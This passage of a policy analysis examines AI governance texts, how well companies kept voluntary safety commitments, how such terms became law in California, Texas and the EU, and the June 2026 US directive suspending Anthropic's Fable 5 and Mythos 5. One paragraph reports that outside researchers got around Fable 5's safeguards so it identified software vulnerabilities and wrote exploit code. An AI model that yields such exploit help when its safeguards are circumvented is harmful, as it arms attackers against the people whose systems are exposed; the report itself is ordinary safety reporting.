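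The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model is biased toward treating a risk as covered wherever a document contains governance-related language. A human reader can make the same mistake. For example, the New Delhi Declaration mentions "security in AI systems" without requiring anyone to act, but a reader could take the phrase for a clause about protecting models.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the same model's scores to separate how often American federal documents mention a risk from how fully they deal with it. The sample was 684 proposed and enacted documents, with activity up to 20 January 2026. A document counted as having good coverage only if it described specific governance measures.

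| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |

Nearly half the documents mention security flaws, but only about one in nine covers them in detail. Privacy is mentioned far more often than the category of cyberattacks and weapons, yet the same number of documents cover each in detail, so counting mentions alone would badly misrepresent the relative attention they get. For each of the 24 risks in the study, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it covered it well.

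These figures mostly describe American domestic policy. Studies of international texts are smaller. Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN. One legal researcher coded six of them by hand, so there was no agreement between coders to measure. Of the 75 concepts found in those six documents, 18 appeared in all of them. Eight of the 13 documents come from EU bodies, and none of the 13 is among the ten texts in the table above.

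The closest match to the 0-to-3 scale is a forum post, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, in which a single scorer rated 21 instruments on 29 risks and got an average of 0.64, compared with 1.5 in the table above. Much of the difference is probably because the table's five themes recur in these texts, whereas the 29 risks include subjects that drafters seldom address, such as the gradual loss of human skills.

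For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), researchers extracted 116 of 587 legal provisions by hand and the rest, including 98 from translated text, with a model's help. A researcher then checked each provision, and two had to validate any with a low confidence rating. For *AI Watermarking* (2026), two researchers coded 49 policy documents themselves, mostly working independently and meeting to discuss themes.

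Vague wording in international texts may also weaken agreement among national policies. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) compares regional AI strategies with those of the countries in each region, and concludes that a regional strategy that is too abstract may produce very little convergence among the region's members. If the same holds for summit declarations, governments could be about as far apart where a row is all 1s as where it is all 0s.

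### Liability, money and military use

If the hypothetical model Kestrel shut down a hospital's network in another country, none of the ten texts would settle who had to compensate the patients. Of the 2026 texts, only the Paris Call raises the subject. Its policy makers "recognize the need" to clarify responsibility for "large-scale damages", including harm that crosses borders. "Recognize" is among the weakest verbs these texts use, and the clause sets no rule on fault, insurance or which country's courts would hear the case. The policy makers also wanted to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty, two aims that may conflict.

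The texts say only slightly more about funding. The Call for Control says countries in every region should have access to trusted evaluation, but it doesn't say who would pay for it. The White House companies promised to invest in security but didn't give an amount. The executive orders go a little further, because presidents can direct federal agencies that have budgets. Biden ordered the National Science Foundation to set up at least four new AI research institutes within 540 days. Trump gave his budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that detect software flaws. The Global Digital Compact, which is not in the table, asks the UN Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and resources in poorer countries.

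Most of the texts leave out military use, and the UN resolution excludes it outright. Biden's Order 14110 mainly left the subject to a separate memorandum, which officials had 270 days to propose. The memorandum was to cover AI in military and intelligence work, including its possible use by adversaries. Trump's Order 14409 requires the military to improve the defence of its own computers but doesn't address AI in weapons.

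Leaving military use to other texts, such as the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, is partly sensible. But the same model can have both civilian and military uses. A government could sign the Paris Call, help to test Kestrel for dangerous hacking abilities, and then use those abilities in a military operation without breaking any promise in the Call.

Whether a text seems silent on a topic can also depend on how a reader searches it. Cupać (2025), in *The Gender Code*, searched international AI documents for references to gender and found one in the OECD's AI principles, none in the Hiroshima Code, and a whole policy area in UNESCO's recommendation. Cupać also notes that general terms such as "non-discrimination" can cover harm to women without mentioning them. For example, a company could test a hiring tool for bias against women under the Hiroshima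 Code's request to assess societal risks, but it could also test only for racial bias and still follow the Code.

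## Whether signatories do what they promised

The scores for the ten texts are based on what the drafters wrote. Scoring what signatories then did is harder, because hardly any of the promises has someone assigned to check it. Researchers therefore split each promise into small claims that an outsider can check in public documents. The score is the number of claims they can confirm.

The total depends heavily on what the researchers accept as confirmation. Suppose Kestrel's developer has promised external red teaming. One researcher might give the point for a sentence in a blog post about working with outside experts, while another might want to see the experts' findings, so the developer could pass or fail for the same conduct.

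### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most thorough assessment so far of whether signatories kept their promises. It scores all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It counts only information that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

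Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 4 points (13.3%).

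| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

Anthropic's score on weight security is a good example of how the points arise. The commitment has three indicators:

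1. **Security practices for the weights.** Anthropic got the point because it had written that it was introducing controls that need two people's approval, along with other measures meant to protect the weights.
2. **A programme to detect insider threats.** Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, indicates that such a programme exists.
3. **Access only for staff who need it.** Anthropic got no point. The policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically say that they restrict access to the weights.

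Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. It may well have restricted access in 2024. If so, one more sentence in its policy disclosing this could have raised the score to 100% without any change in its security.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for weight security, 22.9% in their results and 17% in their abstract. The difference comes entirely from how Palantir, a data-analysis company, is scored. The tables give it full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, but the abstract's average and its count of eleven companies with 0% are only correct if Palantir scored 0%. Excluding Palantir gives an average of 17.8% across the other 15 companies, which is probably the fairest figure. Weight security ranks last by any of these averages.

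Points awarded by default also inflate the score for marking content. Anthropic got all four points although it made no model that produces images or sound. The eight companies whose main models did averaged about 84%, still the highest average for any commitment. Rijsbosch and colleagues' much lower figure of 38% covers image generators in general, not just those of signatories.

The scoring adds up 30 equal points, so commitments with more indicators count for more. There are seven indicators for public reporting and two for rewards to outsiders. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the overall average from 53% to 49%.

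The averages also hide large differences within a theme. On red teaming, seven companies got the point for internal testing and eight for external testing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger on the White House list. On information sharing, all 16 got a point for joining a forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the institute access to new models. Ten companies got credit for "advancing privacy", though the researchers asked what would count as satisfactory.

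The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone was enough to earn two points on information sharing, worth 6.7 percentage points. The rest may reflect better practices, or only that members employ more people to write about their practices.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

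Outsiders can check one promise in the Seoul Commitments without a rubric. According to AGORA's text, companies agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. In these commitments, a company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Microsoft, for example, allows a model it rates as low or medium risk to be released under its normal rules, but requires further review and safeguards for one rated high or critical.

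Sixteen companies signed at the summit, and four joined later. Three of the original signatories already had frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Around the deadline, the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* stood like this:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
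| Something less (2) | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| Nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

By this count, 60% of the signatories kept the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test. It checked the original 16 companies against each part of the promise and found that most had failed on at least one. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, although Meta had published a framework and xAI had published a draft.

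The companies that missed the deadline don't seem to have hurried afterwards. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three from China.

A published framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

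These figures do not mean that companies kept 18% of their Seoul promises. The benchmark is much more demanding than the Seoul text, and industries like aviation have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored only the documents' contents, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

More worryingly, they found that most of the frameworks hedge major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes them weaker than the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Several companies measure risk partly against what their competitors are doing, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules.

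Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The Seoul text allows revisions if companies explain them publicly, and policies need revising to stay current. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision updates a commitment or weakens it.

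The Future of Life Institute similarly concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. Its reviewers graded nine companies, and the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− down to two Fs. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI and chooses what the index measures, although an independent panel does the grading. Stelling and colleagues used different criteria, so the finding that companies weakened their commitments doesn't rest on the institute alone.

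Meta still rose from sixth place to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can rise in a ranking while its promises get weaker, because its place also depends on how its rivals do and on many other factors.

### The OECD's questionnaire for the Hiroshima Code

The Hiroshima Code has no list of signatories, so at first nobody knew whose compliance to check. The G7 therefore asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024) describes. The OECD piloted a questionnaire with 20 organisations and launched it in February 2025.

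Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the first round. The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- reporting publicly on what systems can and can't do
- governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety
- wider benefits to society

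Organisations report voluntarily, and the OECD publishes what they send. It lists the organisations under the Hiroshima brand but doesn't endorse or certify them, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025 and had 24 by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted reports, as did telecoms operators, consultancies and three firms with fewer than ten employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that had informed the questionnaire's design submitted a report.

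The OECD's own analysis of 20 reports, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, was fairly positive. According to the announcement, which EACCNY reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organisations have increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks.

Bogen and colleagues were less impressed, finding most answers high-level and hard to verify. Many organisations didn't distinguish current practices from plans. Organisations described their red teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. On privacy, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but give little detail about, for example, how they hide personal information in training data. The two reviews are compatible, since the OECD set out what organisations wrote and Bogen and colleagues also asked whether a reader could check it.

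The form is partly to blame. Many of its questions amount to "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer with "yes" and a paragraph of reassurance. The OECD also let organisations choose their scope. Thirteen reported on the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A customer comparing two suppliers may find that one report describes how the company is governed and the other describes a particular model.

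Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detailed answers and linked to their own policies instead. A company can later edit or delete those pages, so a report that relies on links is a poor record of what the company promised that year.

The questionnaire does seem to have been useful inside companies. Bogen and colleagues conclude that filling it in can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. That benefit is separate from letting the public check on companies.

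In 2026 the OECD introduced a streamlined version of its reporting framework, which it expects to help small and medium-sized firms in particular, according to IT-Online. The OECD will use reports submitted by 1 September in its next review, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A shorter form should attract more reports, but it won't make them easier to verify unless the OECD also asks for evidence.

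### Scoring governments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto applies a similar approach to governments. After each summit it selects some of the leaders' commitments and looks for evidence that each member acted on them. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failing to comply. The group then averages the scores. If five of eight members score +1, two score 0 and one scores −1, the average is

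(5 − 1) ÷ 8 = +0.5

which the group would also express as 75%, since −1 corresponds to 0% and +1 to 100%.

Governments pass laws and budgets in public, which makes them easier to score than companies in one respect. But the method scores each promise as the leaders wrote it, so a high score can reflect a modest promise. A government that promised to "encourage dialogue" could earn +1 by holding a few meetings, while one that promised a strict law and passed half of it might get 0.

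In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) found that digital matters accounted for 47% of the commitments G7 leaders made at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The share fell at the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, although Bitter considers the commitments there more substantial. At Evian, the leaders agreed to share data and to have "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. They also agreed to use their group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate".

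Bitter's figures are counts of promises and don't measure compliance. The research group usually finishes its scoring shortly before the next summit, so the Evian commitments don't have a final score yet. The leaders didn't specify how much data a government must share, so analysts will have to decide how much earns a +1.

### What public evidence leaves out

Wang and colleagues give a zero when they find no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose what it does. Nvidia, for example, got no point for an insider-threat programme. It offers related services to its customers but doesn't clearly disclose that it uses them itself. Of the 15 companies to which the indicator applied, only Anthropic earned the point. If Anthropic's statement is true, anywhere from one to 15 of them could have such a programme, and reading the same documents more carefully won't narrow the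 range.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can't safely disclose everything about their security, but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights. Companies could therefore disclose somewhat more than most do.

A point is also weak evidence that a company behaves well overall. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company was doing something else that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

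Scoring from public documents favours companies that publish a lot, but publishing also lets reviewers see when a company weakens its commitments. Anthropic came first in the scores of Stelling and colleagues and of the Future of Life Institute, and it is also one of the companies that reviewers found had weakened their commitments. If critics punish companies more for weakening a published framework than for never publishing one, they give companies a reason to promise less.

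Researchers can also ask companies directly. Five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in its December 2025 index, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Such answers fill some gaps in what companies disclose, but they are still self-reported.

Auditors with access to internal records could see much more. In September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), a deadline that makes this promise unusually easy to check. But they will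 be hiring their own auditors, and the public will learn little if the findings stay private.

### Did the promises change anything?

Even a perfect audit would show only what a company does, not what it would have done without the promise. The usual way to estimate that is to compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, but nearly all the leading Western developers signed, and non-signatories such as DeepSeek differ from them in too many other ways for the comparison to work.

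The timing of the safety frameworks is the best evidence that promises changed practice. Three of the 20 Seoul signatories had a framework before the summit. By around the deadline, nine of the other 17 had published one, if xAI's draft counts, including companies as different as Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. They are unlikely to have all written the same kind of document within nine months without a shared promise and a deadline. Some of the four companies that signed later may have joined because they already had a framework, but that would explain only a few of the nine.

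The opposing case is that companies mostly promised what they were already doing or had other reasons to do. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, which any company selling a product would want to advertise. Six of the eight companies making audio or image models sat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that existed two years before the White House commitments. Companies scored much lower on securing weights and paying outsiders to find flaws, which cost money and attract few customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September 2023 group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

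Both accounts are probably right about different promises. The Seoul deadline very likely caused several companies to write and publish frameworks they would otherwise have delayed or never written. There is much less evidence that the White House commitments changed how companies test or secure their models. The effect of any voluntary promise will also become harder to isolate, because European and Californian law now gives developers a separate reason to have a framework.

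It matters more whether a framework ever makes a company do something burdensome. A fairly good example is from May 2025, when Anthropic strengthened security for Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy because it could not rule out that the model was dangerously capable of helping people make weapons. But Anthropic had adopted that policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit.

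## How voluntary terms become law, or lapse

Companies that published safety frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025 had promised in Seoul to do so. Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to have a framework, and the state can fine those that don't. Voluntary terms can gain legal force in four main ways. Legislators copy them into a statute, a law refers to a technical standard that contains them, a government makes them a condition of its purchases, or a regulator accepts a voluntary code as proof that a company has complied with a broader law. Terms can also lapse. Many did in the United States in 2025, and some later returned in another form.

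### Safety frameworks, from Seoul to Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The Seoul summit was not the law's only source, since a California senator had introduced SB 1047, an earlier bill requiring safety protocols, three months before the summit.

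The requirement to publish a framework changed considerably on its way into the statute:

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The duty | Publish a framework | "Write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one |
| The danger | "Severe risks", undefined | "Catastrophic risk", defined by deaths, injuries and damage |
| The threshold | Where a risk would be "deemed intolerable" | Where a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk |
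| If the risk is too high | "Not develop or deploy a model or system at all" | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding on release |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish them with a justification within 30 days, if material |
| Enforcement | None | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

Unlike the voluntary promise, the law is binding, but it covers fewer risks. The definition in the text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) is limited to foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. If a model helped criminals attack 400 hospitals, at a cost of $2 million each and without injuring anyone, most people would call that severe. The $800 million total would still be below California's threshold, even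 if a court treated the attacks as one incident.

The strongest clause agreed in Seoul, the promise not to deploy a dangerous model, did not become law, though legislators tried to enact something like it. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it before she signed the act.

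The ban can still return through a company's own framework. If a company writes that it will hold back any model above a certain threshold and then releases one, California can penalise it for breaking its own rules. But this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may consider", a phrase already common in these frameworks. The fine is small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, which is just large enough to owe the full set of duties.

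The amended New York law largely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and adds a registration scheme for large developers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

State laws can lapse too, because Congress can override them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework urging Congress to set a single national standard, according to a Hoover Institution timeline. OpenAI has proposed what the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the provisions of the California, New York and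 Illinois laws and then bar states from adding to them. That would extend the requirement to the whole country, but if Congress adopted a weaker version, no state could strengthen it.

### Technical standards

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published this companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024. The profile is a long list of suggested actions, including red teaming and tracking provenance, and does not itself require anyone to take them.

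Texas then gave companies a legal reason to follow NIST's profile. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, a company accused of a violation has a defence if it found the problem through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the profile or a similar recognised framework. The Act took effect in January 2026, nearly a year after Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the profile.

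Referring to the latest version keeps the law current but lets a federal agency change the requirements for the defence without a vote in Texas. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework.

California refers to standards more loosely. According to the bill digest on Plural Policy, a developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" incorporating national standards. A company could meet this requirement by explaining why it doesn't follow a particular standard.

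### Government purchasing

A government can set terms for what it buys without passing a statute, so it can add or drop them quickly. In Order 14110, Biden told the White House budget office to advise agencies on red teaming and on labelling the output of generative AI. In autumn 2024 the office issued a memo on buying AI that turned much of its advice into contract terms, starting with solicitations issued from late March 2025. The Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April, less than two weeks after those terms began to apply. That July, Trump used purchasing to restrict agencies from using models that he considered ideologically biased.

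The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* warns developers that the classified tests created by Order 14409 could also inform future procurement standards. If they do, a company that skips the voluntary scheme could lose its federal customers.

A large buyer can also press a company to give up a safeguard. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its usage policy's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal court blocked the designation in March, ruling that it was retaliation for protected speech, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

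### The EU's code as proof of compliance

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but gives little detail about how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to provide that detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the code is formally voluntary, but companies can demonstrate compliance with the Act by signing and following it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers, up to the same maximum as for breaches of the Act's labelling rules.

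Signatories to the code write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, which is the part of the Seoul promise that the American states dropped. The company still judges what is acceptable, but the AI Office can read its reasoning and object. The public sees less than in California, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

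The two laws also differ on which models they cover. California's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, while the EU's presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. The EU law would therefore cover the hypothetical hacking model Kestrel, trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, but California's would not.

### What outlived Order 14110

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and about 15 months after Biden signed it. His administration said that Biden's rules imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". The revocation ended companies' duty to report large training runs and test results. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it, so no regulation kept the duty in force.

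Most of the work that agencies had already finished survived the revocation, including NIST's Generative AI Profile. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, also survived. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it continued to test models under agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government by June 2026, so that work began before the revocation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026.

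The binding reporting duty therefore ended in a day, and companies that objected to it only had to wait for a new president. The voluntary testing continued because the agreements did not depend on the order and suited both the companies and the agency.

The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. On 2 June Trump signed Order 14409, with its voluntary scheme for early government access to models. Biden had required reports, whereas Trump invited developers to hand over the model itself, so PPC Land is only partly right to call this "a full circle". Republican Senator Josh Hawley said he would go further and make reporting and monitoring mandatory (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

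### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Three days after the release, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were. The ban included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

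Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. That is evidence against the need for a recall, though Anthropic had a stake in the matter because it lost the sales. The government did not publish the directive or its reasons, so outsiders cannot compare its argument with Anthropic's.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never used them this broadly.

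The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the terms in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

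On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and said it would join the cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump had ordered. Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that leaves either scheme. But Anthropic had just lost its two newest models for almost three weeks, so it would have to consider how Commerce might respond if it left.

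OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came on the same day as the partial return of Mythos 5. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or the release to start with only about 20 partners. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, but in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

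### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner argues that these events together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He makes the case in the Lawfare article on the framework's open questions and at greater length for the Center for American Progress. He says the administration now decides what standards a leading model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that the controls on Anthropic are an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president doing so in secret and without explicit authority from Congress.

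The criticism also comes from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, recalls its author's warning, made when Trump signed the order, that the testing programme was really involuntary pre-approval. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

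In section 3(c) of the order, however, Trump expressly denied authorising any mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created such a system by order without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him. But Commerce did not need Order 14409 to restrict Anthropic's models, because the order left the department's powers under other statutes intact. So even if the denial is accurate about the order, developers can learn little from it about what will happen if they refuse.

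Under an ordinary licence, a company has to ask first, an official can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. OpenAI's launch had the first two features in practice. Evidence for a penalty comes mainly from Anthropic's case. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the directive, as seems likely, his refusal led the government to compel the company. But this is only one case, and the government's stated reason was a security flaw.

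Conner's description fits June and early July well, but whether it still fits is harder to tell because the administration has withheld the framework. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the 30 records on the government's list of withheld records are messages to AI laboratories identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and the latest is from 17 September. Officials were therefore still clearing partners seven weeks after the date on the framework. It is unclear from the list whether a laboratory could have ignored these messages.

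The government cited national security as one reason for withholding the framework. Yet Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies only the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for covered models. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that the national cyber director has also told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

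This arrangement is worse for developers than formal licensing in one respect, because licensing would normally let them read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly recommends that Congress define each agency's role by statute, with CAISI leading the evaluations.

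### Relying on another country's order

The first risk for other governments is that an American policy they depend on is revoked, as Order 14110 was and Order 14409 could just as easily be. A ministry that had planned in 2024 to learn about large American models from the reports Order 14110 required would have lost that source at once, with no treaty to invoke and no right to be consulted.

The second is that a voluntary American policy has compulsory powers behind it. The European Commission spent weeks seeking access to Mythos, and Anthropic told it that access required permission from the US government, according to PPC Land, which cited people familiar with the talks. On 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement. Eleven days later the directive cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5. It did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, so the agreement may have survived, but European officials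 had learned how quickly access could end. Some European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch".

The directive did not exempt allies. Its wording would have shut out even the non-American staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at an event for Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. A State Department representative told The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive". That is reasonable as general policy, but it would not reassure a hospital in Seoul or Sydney whose software had stopped working. War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause may push governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper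 and nearly as good.

A partner government can reduce its exposure by relying on agreements between institutes, which outlasted the 2025 revocation, or on its own law. The EU has gone furthest in relying on its own law, since the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But a directive like the one of 12 June would forbid that access to European officials when the developer is American, and the developer would then have to break either European or American law.

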